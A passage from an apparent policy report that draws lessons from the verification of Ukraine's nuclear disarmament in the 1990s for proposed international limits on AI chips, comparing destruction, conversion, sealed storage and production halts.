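Each missile had three main motors, so 163 motors amount to about 54 missiles. That matches the 46 missiles from the silos plus some of the 14 spares, but it conflicts with FAS, which states that 60 RT-23s had left for Russia by May 1994. The FAS figure may refer to warheads, which Ukraine was then sending to Russia under an agreement signed that January.

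Ukraine did not want to burn the motors because of the pollution, and preferred to wash out the fuel with water. In fiscal year 2003 the Pentagon told Ukraine that it would not provide a plant for this, and it offered several times to help with burning or detonation instead. Ukraine did not accept, so the United States paid for safe storage while the fuel aged.

Observers could easily have missed the problem. In 2001 the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Eliminates Last of Its Strategic Bombers* stated that all of Ukraine's ICBMs had been removed from their silos and that they "have been destroyed". It listed 32 RT-23s as eliminated and 14 silos as still to be eliminated. These add up to the 46 silos, so the missile count was probably based on silos rather than motors.

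START I encouraged this way of counting, because Ukraine could bring its deployed force to zero by destroying its silos. Any missile left over then fell under the separate ceiling on stored missiles of mobile types. Under the protocol, it counted toward that ceiling until the owner had disposed of the fuel and crushed or cut up the casings. But when START I expired in December 2009, at least 99 of the motors still held their fuel, and the treaty's limits no longer applied to them.

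Ukraine eventually developed its own washout process. In April 2011 President Viktor Yanukovych opened an industrial plant at Pavlohrad that removed the fuel for use in commercial explosives. He called it the first of nine main facilities for the job. The United States supplied an incinerator for the empty casings, and it opened in May 2013. *Pavlograd Chemical Plant* reports that workers had by then emptied 64 motors containing about 1,000 tons of fuel. That was 39 per cent of the motors but only a fifth of the fuel, so they had probably started with the smaller motors from the upper stages.

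American technical assistance ended in December 2018. Voice of America reported that more than 1,800 tons of old fuel remained in January 2020. The plant's director, Leonid Shiman, said he had no money to dispose of it safely and warned that the local ecosystem would need almost 80 years to recover from an accident.

Russian missiles struck Pavlohrad on the night of 30 April 2023 and caused an enormous explosion. *Ukrainian and Russian attacks on fuel depots. Day 432 of the war* (2023), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that the attack killed two civilians, wounded 40 people and destroyed a factory that had stored rocket fuel. The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group that analyses war footage, traced the explosion to the chemical plant and saw burning pieces of solid fuel flying out of it.

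That makes the old motors the most likely cause, but not the only possible one. The War Zone's *Massive Shockwave From Russian Strike May Have Been A Rocket Storage Facility* cites reports that the plant also made fuel for Ukraine's current missiles and stored landmines awaiting destruction. Satellite pictures in The War Zone's *Incredible Destruction Seen At Ukrainian Rocket Storage Site* (2023) show a large crater where a single building had stood behind earth banks, and severe damage to almost everything around it. They cannot show what was in the building, so it is unclear how much RT-23 fuel the explosion consumed and how much is still at Pavlohrad.

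The stored motors were never close to being a usable missile force, because Ukraine had no warheads for them, its silos were gone and the fuel was past its useful life. The disarmament had worked militarily, but the people of Pavlohrad lived beside the fuel for more than two decades.

### Missiles "eliminated" by sending them to Russia

Ukraine also inherited 130 liquid-fuelled SS-19s. The Arms Control Association lists all 130 as "eliminated", but according to FAS, Russia reused 19 of them after Ukraine took them off duty. The SS-19 was not a mobile type, so START I did not require inspectors to watch each missile being destroyed. The crater at a silo did not show whether its missile had been scrapped or sent to a Russian base.

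This was not necessarily cheating, because the aim in Ukraine was to leave the country without nuclear weapons, and moving a missile to Russia achieved that as well as destroying it. But it did not reduce the number of SS-19s that Russia could use. The Arms Control Association made this distinction more clearly for aircraft, listing the 11 heavy bombers and 582 cruise missiles that Ukraine gave Russia to pay its gas debts separately from those that Ukraine had destroyed.

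AI chips would be much easier to ship abroad than a missile weighing about 100 tonnes. A government that exported its chips could truthfully report a smaller stock while the buyer kept using them. An agreement meant to reduce the world's computing power would therefore have to record exports separately from destruction and track the exported chips to their new owners.

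## Did anyone verify that the warheads were dismantled?

Only Ukraine had a right to monitor how Russia dismantled the warheads that left Ukraine, and the evidence about what Ukrainian monitors saw is thin and contradictory. The United States paid part of the cost but never checked that the warheads were dismantled. Scientists have since worked out how inspectors could follow a warhead to its destruction without learning its design, but no treaty has used their methods.

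### Ukraine halts the transfers

Budjeryn (2022), in *Proliferation and Succession*, reports that Ukraine inherited 1,240 warheads on ICBMs, about 600 on cruise missiles carried by bombers, and some 2,600 tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range bombs, shells and missiles for battlefield use. Russia collected the tactical weapons first, starting at the end of 1991. Estimates of their number range from about 2,200 to 4,200. There was no public declaration of the starting number, so an outside observer could not have told whether every weapon that left Ukraine reached a dismantlement plant.

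Some people tried to arrange a check early in the withdrawal. Paine and Cochran, in *Kiev Conference*, describe a workshop in December 1991 that they attended for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. They brought a dozen kits for tagging and sealing warheads. General Sergei Zelentsov, chief engineer of the Soviet nuclear weapons directorate, told them he would allow no inspections "by strangers". He added that tags were unnecessary because every Soviet warhead had a serial number and army inspectors followed it from production to dismantlement, an assurance that depended on trust in the army.

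Viktor Batiuk of the Ukrainian foreign ministry said at the same meeting that Ukraine would accept having its own military take part instead of international inspectors. For final proof, it would rely on international safeguards over the plutonium and uranium from the warheads.

On 12 March 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk stopped the transfers, saying that Ukraine had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Switches Signals Again on Nuclear Weapons* reported a stronger charge, that Russia was not dismantling them at all. He may well have been right about most of them, even if Russia was acting in good faith. One of Yeltsin's advisers had told Paine and Cochran that two sites were dismantling about 1,500 warheads a year, and the American intelligence chief told Congress that some 15,000 were due for elimination. At that rate the work would take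 a decade, and many weapons from Ukraine would sit in storage for years first.

Within a month the two governments reached a compromise. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011) reports that Ukraine dropped its demand for international supervision and Russia agreed to let Ukrainians monitor the dismantlement. The presidents signed an agreement on removal procedures on 18 April, according to the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, and the trains started again.

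Ukraine's government then lost track of the tactical weapons. Kravchuk told reporters on a visit to Washington in early May that about half of them had left Ukraine. The next day he said that all of them had left except those of the Black Sea Fleet, whose ownership was in dispute. Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, suggests that either the defence ministry had not informed the president or the Russians had not informed the Ukrainians. Ukraine had given up nearly all its tactical weapons before Russia could have dismantled more than a fraction of them.

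### What the Ukrainian monitors saw

In Kyiv in September 1993, Cochran complained that neither government had published the monitoring agreement or explained how it worked. *Nuclear Warhead Destruction* (Cochran 1993) says only that the agreement "ostensibly" let Ukraine confirm the dismantlement.

Interfax's *Russia, Ukraine negotiate implementation of nuclear ammunition disposal agreements* gives the clearest official outline, reporting that Ukraine monitored the dismantlement of the tactical warheads at Russian Atomic Energy Ministry facilities until 2001. A Ukrainian delegation, led by an officer from the general staff's verification department, later went to Moscow to sum up the results because the disposal was complete. The 2001 end date, nine years after the last shipment, is consistent with the backlog at the plants. But Interfax does not name the facilities or describe what the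 monitors did there.

The ministry had four plants that could have dismantled the warheads, all in closed cities in the Urals and western Russia: Sverdlovsk-45, Zlatoust-36, Penza-19 and the Avangard plant at Arzamas-16. Bukharin explains in *The changing Russian and US nuclear weapon complexes* that Russia dismantled each warhead at the plant that had assembled it. Avangard worked mainly on weapons for the navy and air force, so it probably received some of the tactical weapons from Ukraine. The others would have gone to the plants that had assembled them, so monitors would have needed access to several plants to follow them all.

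Oleksandr Skipalskiy, who headed Ukraine's military intelligence in the 1990s, gave RFE/RL a very different account. He said the Russians showed the Ukrainian observers "some building", told them it was the processing facility, and let nobody inside. He concluded that no one had witnessed the disposal. Skipalskiy had opposed the transfers at the time, was speaking decades later, and did not claim to have been one of the observers. His is still the only detailed description of the monitoring by a senior Ukrainian official.

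Both accounts could be true. Monitors might have regularly visited the ministry's plants for years and checked documents without ever entering a room where workers took a warhead apart. They could still have learned something useful from outside the room. Some proposed inspection schemes keep inspectors out during the work but let them measure everything that enters and leaves. Without any measurements, a monitor who saw the building would have learned almost nothing about the warheads.

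Even less is known about the strategic warheads, which came off Ukraine's ICBMs and cruise missiles between 1994 and 1996. In February 1994 Russia agreed that Ukrainian experts could monitor their dismantlement too. Pifer writes that the Russian military considered this nearly unprecedented, but he does not describe any visit that followed.

### Warheads for reactor fuel

Before giving up the strategic warheads, Ukraine wanted payment for the highly enriched uranium inside them, which contains a large share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. Mixed with ordinary uranium, it becomes low-enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station but not a bomb.

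*Diplomaticheskii Marafon* (Dubinin 2005), the Russian negotiator's memoir, recounts the first round of talks with Ukraine in January 1993. The Ukrainian delegation opened by claiming ownership of the warheads and said it had not decided where to dismantle them. It also raised the idea of building a dismantlement plant in Ukraine with American money. With its own plant, Ukraine would not have needed to trust Russian reports, but Dubinin thought the idea too unrealistic to deserve a detailed reply. He wrote that no serious specialist would risk taking apart another country's warheads.

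Russia then offered fuel equal in value to the uranium in the warheads, minus its own costs. The Ukrainians lacked the data to work out how much fuel that should be, and their only source for the figures was Russia, which would be supplying the fuel. They told the Russians that they did not want to miscalculate.

The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Its annex provided for Ukrainian representatives to monitor the dismantlement of Ukraine's warheads in Russia. Within ten months, Ukraine was to remove the warheads from all its RT-23s and send Russia at least 200 warheads from its RT-23s and SS-19s. In the same period, Russia was to send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. In return for giving up its whole arsenal, Ukraine also received security assurances and American money for destroying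 its silos and missiles.

The public text said only that Ukraine would transfer the warheads "in the shortest possible time". Kravchuk gave the final date, 1 June 1996, in a private letter because he expected trouble in parliament if the date became known. In another private letter, Yeltsin promised to compensate Ukraine for the tactical weapons removed in 1992. Russia did this by writing off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt, and kept the promise quiet so that other former Soviet republics would not ask for the same.

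In February Russia and Ukraine agreed monthly schedules for the warheads and the fuel, so neither had to trust the other with much at a time. Ukraine sent 60 warheads in March, about 3 per cent of its roughly 1,900 strategic warheads. If Russia had refused to send any fuel, Ukraine could have stopped with more than 1,800 left, while Russia risked at most the fuel it had already shipped. Ukraine was committing only about a tenth of its warheads over the ten-month opening stage.

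Russia had to pay to make the fuel before it received much in return, and its atomic energy ministry was short of cash. The United States therefore advanced Russia $60 million, which it would deduct from what it owed Russia under a separate contract to buy uranium.

The exchange continued despite several disputes. Ukraine complained in the spring of 1994 that the fuel was late, and it began to arrive in April. *The Lost Nuclear Missile Shield of Ukraine*, a Ukrainian memoir (Filatov, 2019), records that Russian factories were still having production difficulties in January 1996, when 26 per cent of the warheads had not yet been moved. A dispute over the debt write-off nearly stopped the final shipments that May. Ukraine still had warheads it could withhold, and the governments settled in time for the last two trains to leave on 31 May, a day before the secret deadline.

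Ukraine could count the fuel rods as they arrived, and Russia could count the warheads, but the fuel deliveries were not evidence that Russia had dismantled any warheads. Russia had enough uranium to supply all the fuel it owed Ukraine and leave every warhead intact. Its atomic energy minister said in 1993 that the 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium it was selling to the United States made up about 40 per cent of its stock, which implies a total of some 1,250 tonnes. Once the last warheads had left for Russia, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold if it suspected that Russia had not dismantled them.

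### Why the United States did not check

On 1 June 1996 the White House announced that Ukraine was free of nuclear weapons. Its fact sheet, included in Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994), states that "Russia is dismantling the removed nuclear warheads" but mentions no American inspection. Russia and Ukraine had kept Washington informed about the shipments, but American officials had no way to check what they heard about the dismantlement.

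American officials knew little about the warheads even while they were still in Ukraine. Until the autumn of 1993, they assumed that Russian troops guarded the storage bunkers. They then learned in a casual conversation with Ukrainian officials that all the guards were Ukrainian. Pifer writes that the Russians confirmed this and seemed unworried, although they had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution.

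The United States had no treaty right to look further, since START I did not require either side to dismantle warheads. It could have negotiated a separate arrangement, but Russian officials insisted on access to American warheads in return. Paine and Cochran blamed the Bush administration for refusing. By their account, it argued that reductions each side had announced unilaterally should not be subject to verification. They thought its real worry was that inspections would expose weapon designs and restrict future production. Russian officials assured them that Moscow would accept a reasonable American proposal. Those officials risked little by saying so, because no proposal was likely, and Zelentsov's hostility suggests that the Russian military would have resisted one.

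Congress pushed for verification. It tied the first $400 million of Nunn-Lugar money to a presidential certification that the recipients were committed to helping the United States verify the dismantlement of warheads. When the Senate approved START I in 1992, it also told the president to seek arrangements for monitoring warheads in connection with START II. Cochran complained a year later that the Clinton administration had made no effort to do so and had asked a House committee to drop a requirement to report on progress. START II never entered into force, so there was no treaty to attach such arrangements to.

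Both countries had real reasons for secrecy. Bukharin explains that they probably dismantled old warheads in the same buildings, and even the same rooms, where they maintained the warheads they were keeping. An inspector could learn about warhead materials from a few grains of dust. The pace of work was also sensitive, because a sudden rush of one type of warhead into the plant might reveal that the type had a serious defect.

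The US Department of Energy estimated that the first inspection at Pantex, the Texas plant that dismantles American warheads, would cost $6 million and that later ones would cost $2.5 million a year, far less than the $60 million Washington advanced for Ukraine's fuel. Russia would have found the expense harder to bear, because six of its sites took part in dismantling warheads and processing their materials, compared with two in the United States.

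Dismantling warheads also doesn't necessarily shrink the arsenal of a country that is still making them. Russian warheads lasted 10 to 15 years, compared with about 30 for American ones. Bukharin calculated that Russia would have to rebuild 300 to 500 a year to maintain a stockpile of 5,000. Inspectors could therefore have watched hundreds of genuine warheads being dismantled each year while the arsenal stayed the same size.

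For this reason, Bukharin and Doyle proposed monitoring the closed assembly plants as well in *Verification of the Shutdown or Converted Status of Excess Warhead Production Capacity* (2002). They aimed to detect production of perhaps tens of warheads a year at a known plant, and accepted that a state could make a few each year at a secret one. Inspectors had monitored the gates of missile factories under the INF Treaty, but warheads are much smaller than missiles, so a cheating state could take them out through a tunnel.

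### Attempts to close the gap

When Clinton and Yeltsin met in Helsinki in March 1997, they agreed that START III would include measures on destroying warheads and making warhead stockpiles more transparent. It would also limit each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2007. Detailed negotiations never began because START II never took effect.

Without a treaty, scientists at American and Russian weapons laboratories kept working on ways to verify warhead dismantlement. The United States spent $25.1 million on the technology in 2000, partly through contracts with the Russian laboratories. The scientists produced detailed proposals, but the two countries' technical experts and security officials did not agree on a common set of procedures.

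Under the uranium purchase, American monitors visited the plants that processed uranium from Russian warheads, but not the plants that took the warheads apart. In a 1993 agreement, Russia agreed to sell the United States low-enriched uranium made from 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, an amount officials equated with about 20,000 warheads. Russian workers cut the uranium parts of the warheads into metal shavings, turned the shavings into oxide powder and diluted the uranium for use in reactors. Deliveries ended in 2013.

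The shavings no longer had the shape of a weapon part, so they didn't reveal Russia's secrets. For the same reason, monitors couldn't tell which warhead the shavings came from, or whether they came from a warhead at all. The monitoring was still useful, because uranium from any source can't go back into a Russian bomb once it has fuelled an American power station.

A similar difficulty arose over plutonium. The United States was helping to build a secure store for it at Mayak in the Urals, and Congress required proof that the plutonium came from retired weapons. But in 1998 Russia began melting down the plutonium cores of its warheads and casting them as two-kilogram spheres. According to Bukharin, it was impossible to verify the plutonium's origin after that step, so American officials had to seek access to where the conversion took place.

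The broadest of these efforts was the Trilateral Initiative, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began with the United States and Russia in September 1996. Its purpose was to work out how the IAEA could monitor plutonium and uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons, to stop them from using it again. The IAEA employs inspectors from many countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help others acquire the bomb, so the inspectors could not be allowed to learn anything about warhead design. By the time the initiative ended in 2002, the participants had drafted a model agreement and developed equipment that could check secret objects. Neither country brought the agreement into force.

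### Following a warhead without seeing inside it

Inspectors would have to establish that an object was a real warhead, and then that the same object reached the plant and was dismantled there. Bukharin describes a procedure for this, based mainly on work at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. It begins at the missile base, where a joint team watches the warhead come off its missile, which is good evidence that it is genuine. The team records the warhead's weight, length and other external dimensions, and uses instruments to check for nuclear material and high explosive.

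Workers then put the warhead in a container. The inspectors attach an identifying tag, and both countries add seals. A video camera records the seals all the way to the dismantlement plant, where the team repeats its measurements. This unbroken record is called a chain of custody. If it breaks at any point, the owner could have swapped the warhead for something else.

The inspectors wait outside while the staff dismantle the warhead. Beforehand, they sweep the empty work area with radiation detectors to make sure no nuclear material is already hidden there, and the staff cover any equipment that might reveal the design. During the work, the inspectors measure every container that enters or leaves. Afterwards, they sweep the area again. If it is clean, the nuclear material in the departing containers must have come from the warhead that went in. The inspectors seal these containers and send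 them to a monitored store, and they may also follow the casing and explosives until workers destroy them.

The tags and seals are fairly simple. Paine and Cochran demonstrated a tag that uses the microscopic scratches on a small patch of metal as a fingerprint. The inspector copies the scratches by pressing special tape onto the metal and can compare the copy with the surface later. Cochran showed how on the back of his wristwatch. Their seals used a loop of fibre-optic cable inside a padlock that crimped the fibres at random. Light shining through the crimped cable made a unique pattern that would change if anyone tampered with the loop.

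Zelentsov objected that sealing a warhead in a canister was dangerous because nobody could then reach it to make it safer. The Americans replied that workers could still open the canister, since a seal only shows whether someone has done so, and that the warhead could be disabled before it was sealed.

It is harder to check that an object is a warhead without exposing its secrets. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons, and a detailed measurement of these could reveal the amount and arrangement of material in a weapon. An information barrier, such as those developed for the Trilateral Initiative, keeps the measurement inside the measuring equipment. The host places the closed container in a shielded chamber with the detectors. A simple computer with no outside connection then tests a few agreed properties, such as whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is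 weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeds a set amount. The equipment shows a green or red light for each property and erases the data.

The host fears that such a machine secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a pass. They can reduce the risk by designing it together and building several copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes another away to examine. The inspector can also test the machine on ordinary radioactive samples that should pass or fail. But once a machine has measured a real warhead, the host is unlikely ever to let it leave the site.

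Even if the machine works correctly, a plain block of weapons-grade plutonium could pass all three tests and get a green light, so the inspectors still need the chain of custody from the missile. They could instead compare each object with a warhead that both sides accept as real. A designer from one of the Soviet weapons laboratories suggested something like this at the Kyiv workshop in 1991, using each warhead's weight and radiation "fingerprint". A block of plutonium would fail this comparison, but the machine would have to store the fingerprint, which is secret.

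Physicists at Princeton University proposed a way around this in 2014. The host secretly loads the detectors in advance with the reverse of the expected pattern. If the object is genuine, the radiation passing through it fills in exactly what is missing, leaving a blank reading. The inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test, so a host who loads a false pattern will probably be caught. The researchers later demonstrated the principle on metal blocks, which is still far from using it in a working dismantlement plant.

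Cochran thought that governments could avoid most of this machinery by telling each other how much nuclear material each type of warhead contained. Each side would then deliver that amount to a monitored store for every warhead it claimed to have dismantled. This would be much cheaper, but it has the same weakness as Ukraine's fuel deliveries. A country with a large reserve of uranium and plutonium could hand over material from the reserve and keep its warheads. Cochran reported that Russia's uranium stock was larger than the highest American intelligence estimate.

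### The Menzingen experiment and the position in 2026

More recent work has tried to avoid measuring warheads. On 8 March 2023 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held a mock inspection at a former air-defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes the imaginary treaty behind the inspection. The parties had agreed to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites at bases with aircraft or missiles that could deliver them, and the inspectors had to confirm that none remained.

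Confirming that a container holds no nuclear weapon is much easier than verifying dismantlement. With no weapon inside, the owner has no warhead design to hide and can let inspectors measure the contents openly. Inspectors also don't need to know how many weapons the country has or follow each one to a dismantlement plant.

UNIDIR wrote a model protocol, borrowing procedures from New START and from a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The Swiss army provided the site, and specialists from Princeton and the Swiss laboratory at Spiez were among the partners. The inspectors used two types of radiation measurement to check that objects were not nuclear, including methods that direct radiation at an object instead of relying on what it emits on its own. These methods help detect highly enriched uranium, whose own radiation is weak and easy to block. The organisers also bought satellite images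 to support the inspection.

Podvig concludes that the experiment showed the approach to be workable. A team could carry out the procedures at a real military site, but everyone there was cooperating, so the experiment was a weaker test of whether inspectors could catch a determined cheat. Inspectors who found a storage site empty also could not tell from that whether the weapons had been dismantled or merely moved. Podvig accepts that a country could bring them back, but argues that keeping them at a few central stores would still make a crisis less dangerous and make the weapons easier to eliminate later.

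Such an agreement would suit the weapons that past treaties left out. The United States had about 230 non-strategic nuclear weapons in 2023, roughly 100 of them in Europe, and Russia was thought to have about 1,800. In 2020 the two governments briefly discussed freezing their total numbers of warheads, but Russia called the American proposals for intrusive verification "unacceptable". The reciprocity that its officials had demanded in 1991 was no longer enough for Russia to accept such verification.

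New START came closer to counting real warheads than any earlier treaty. It counted those mounted on deployed missiles, but not those in storage. Since it expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia have had no treaty right to count even the warheads mounted on each other's missiles.

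## What AI hardware might be retired, and by what means?

The most detailed proposal for international limits on AI hardware, a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, would leave most chips running. Governments would gather their AI chips at declared sites, where inspectors could check how the owners used them. The draft covers destruction mainly in a rule for broken and surplus chips. Members of the US Congress have proposed banning certain AI systems and halting construction of data centres. A future agreement could retire chips in large numbers. Governments could destroy the chips, disable them, lock them away, or stop making new ones and wait for the old ones to wear out.

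### What the proposals ask for

The United States and China would lead the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. A technical body would keep the records and coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. Every member would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find all its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring them into declared facilities. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place or work together over a network, so three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit. A large data centre could stay where it was and remain privately owned. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move the chips to a larger centre and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

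Each government would submit a register of the location, type and number of the chips in its clusters, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days, about twice as often as the parties to START I updated theirs. It would also have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

The rules on training depend on the size of the run. Runs of up to 10²² operations (about a week on 16 H100s) would need no permission. Between 10²² and the prohibited level of 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A lower ceiling of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of models that existed when the agreement began. Many developers have published the weights of such models, so governments couldn't stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues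 think governments could prevent major modifications.

Under START I, a silo counted until its owner had finished demolishing it. Similarly, under the draft, a broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until the technical body had arranged certification of its destruction. Owners could not destroy chips without oversight, presumably because they could otherwise hide working chips and report them as scrap. They also could not salvage or resell parts without permission, whereas START I let a country keep a destroyed missile's guidance electronics. The draft leaves the approved methods of destruction to an annex that has not yet been written.

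Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that outperforms people in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

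In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their proposal, Sanders and Casar would have the new agency supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". They mean AI systems, and the summary mentions export controls but not chips. According to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. An owner can stop possessing a model by deleting every copy of its weights, but the chips that ran it would still work.

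The bill has little chance of passing soon. Cappelletti (2026) notes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Republican-controlled Congress has struggled to agree even on much milder rules.

Sanders had already proposed a limit on physical infrastructure in March, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes its central clause, which would stop "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects". The moratorium would last until Congress passed a law expressly ending it. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips and other computing hardware to some countries, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Without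 such a ban, companies that could not install their chips in the United States might send them abroad.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would leave the hardware in place. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous. The companies would have to build the technical means to comply. Such an order could take effect much faster than demolition, but the government could lift it just as quickly.

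### Which hardware is specific to AI

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory beside the processor that supply it with data quickly. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large amount of this memory and by their circuits for multiplying matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in neural networks. Both parts are hard to replace because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory. Halting the supply of this memory would delay new AI chips even if the processor factories kept running.

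The rest of a data centre is less specialised. A country with an electronics industry could build more servers, which hold the chips on circuit boards alongside ordinary processors. Fast switches and cables matter more, because they let thousands of chips train one model together, but scientific supercomputers need similar equipment. Power supplies and cooling plants are useful to almost any data centre. Scher and colleagues include networking, power and cooling equipment in their definition of AI hardware, but their numerical limits apply to chips.

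Retiring this supporting equipment too would make restarting slower. A country that destroyed its chips but kept a building with power and cooling could start work again as soon as it obtained new chips. But removing the building would also deprive ordinary computing of a useful site, and the country could probably find electricity and cooling elsewhere more easily than new chips.

Chip factories have the longest-lasting effect on a country's computing power, because a shipment of AI chips adds to it for a few years while a factory can keep supplying new ones. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run. Those plants depend on machines that print very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The draft would therefore generally allow members to sell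 chips to each other, but it would require both the United States and China to approve any sale of chip-making equipment.

Russia couldn't easily replace its RT-23 missiles because the factory was in Ukraine. Most countries that now use AI chips also depend on foreign factories. China is an important exception because it is developing its own supply chain. Taiwan presents a diplomatic difficulty as well as a technical one, because it could not readily join a treaty led by China. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear materials.

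Closing a factory would also affect people who have nothing to do with AI, because some of the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips. Inspectors could instead stay at the factory and track the AI chips from production to installation. The draft would stop AI chip production only at plants where this monitoring wasn't possible, though its governing council could also cap the total number of chips made each year.

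### Destroying chips or disabling them

Destruction is the most permanent way to retire a chip, because nobody could repair a thoroughly crushed chip and the owner would have to buy or make another. It is also much easier than demolishing a silo, since ordinary industrial machinery can crush a chip. Removing the chips from their servers and matching them to a register would probably take the most time. Inspectors could watch the whole process.

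Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the industry that made them. If they decommissioned only the chips, new production could replace them much sooner. An agreement to destroy chips would therefore have little lasting effect without a limit on production.

The main expense would be the loss of the chips. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them would have cost about $3 billion, though their value would fall with age. By comparison, the contract to demolish the Minuteman III silos in North Dakota was worth about $13.8 million. The Air Force had already removed the missiles from those silos, whereas many AI chips would still be earning money for private companies. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property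 for public use, so an American programme could be expensive even if crushing the chips cost little.

Conversion would let owners keep the chips for some purposes and make them less useful for others. The most practical version would replace the fast connections between groups of chips with slow ones. This would obstruct large training runs, in which thousands of chips must constantly exchange the results of their calculations. The chips could still be used for inference, or running existing models, because a smaller group of chips can answer users' questions with much less communication with the rest of the data centre.

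The new network equipment would cost far less than the chips. Inspectors could examine the cables and switches, and monitor them with tamper-proof cameras between visits. But a technician could undo the work by reconnecting the fast equipment. The United States and Russia disagreed over whether bolted covers made the conversion of Trident launch tubes too easy to reverse. START II's negotiators tried to avoid such a dispute by requiring converted SS-18 silos to contain five metres of concrete, which is much harder to remove than a slow cable.

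Scher and colleagues also warn that this method depends on the training algorithms of 2025. Developers might find ways to train well over slow connections, or to improve models mainly by giving them more computing time during inference. In either case, chips converted safely under the old methods could become useful for forbidden work without being rewired.

Governments could instead limit what the chips can do. The draft allows caps on the speed or numerical precision of their calculations, and provides for controls that could switch them off remotely. Such controls might be harder for owners to reverse than a change of cables, but existing chips probably have security flaws that would let owners get around the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that robust controls would take two to five years to develop.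 They think technicians could then retrofit existing chips within another one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

### Storing chips or letting them wear out

Sealed storage would be a middle course, in which the owner switches the chips off and inspectors verify that they stay off. The draft requires this wherever other methods cannot give enough assurance about how an owner is using the chips. Owners could do it quickly because the chips could stay in their racks, and inspectors could easily check that a sealed room was drawing no power. Inspectors already have suitable equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to agency figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

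Storage would be easier for the owner to accept than destruction, because the owner would lose the income from the chips but keep the chips. It would also make cheating faster, since a government that expelled the inspectors could break the seals and restart an intact data centre, perhaps within days. Storing the chips in another country would make a restart slower, but the owner would have to trust that country to return them. Storage could also preserve chips that would otherwise have worn out, so inspectors might have to guard them for many years unless the agreement set a date for destroying them.

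Governments could halt production of new chips and let the existing stock decline, so nobody would have to give up any they already had at first. Scher and colleagues discuss banning all production as an alternative if the factories could not be monitored. Inspectors would have relatively few factories to watch and could see whether production lines were running. The main drawback would be losing the products and services that the missing chips would have provided. The halt would be easy to reverse while the factories and their staff remained ready.

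But the decline could be slow. Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of an AI chip at "typically only a few years", but that figure probably reflects commercial decisions as well as breakdowns, since companies often replace working chips with faster ones. If no faster ones were available, owners would have a strong reason to keep old chips running and use broken ones for spare parts.

If one chip in ten failed each year, 59 per cent of the original stock would still work after five years and about 35 per cent after ten. Even if one in five failed each year, a third would remain after five years. Better algorithms would also make each surviving chip more useful. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. If that continued for five years, the computation needed would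 fall by a factor of 243, and at the lower failure rate the surviving chips could do the work of roughly 140 times the original stock running the original algorithms.

A halt to chip production would therefore not reduce what a country could do with AI unless research on algorithms also slowed sharply. The same problem affects any fixed limit on chips, including the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. For this reason, Scher and colleagues also propose banning some AI research, though they acknowledge such bans are controversial and normally a bad idea.

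### Destruction or monitored use

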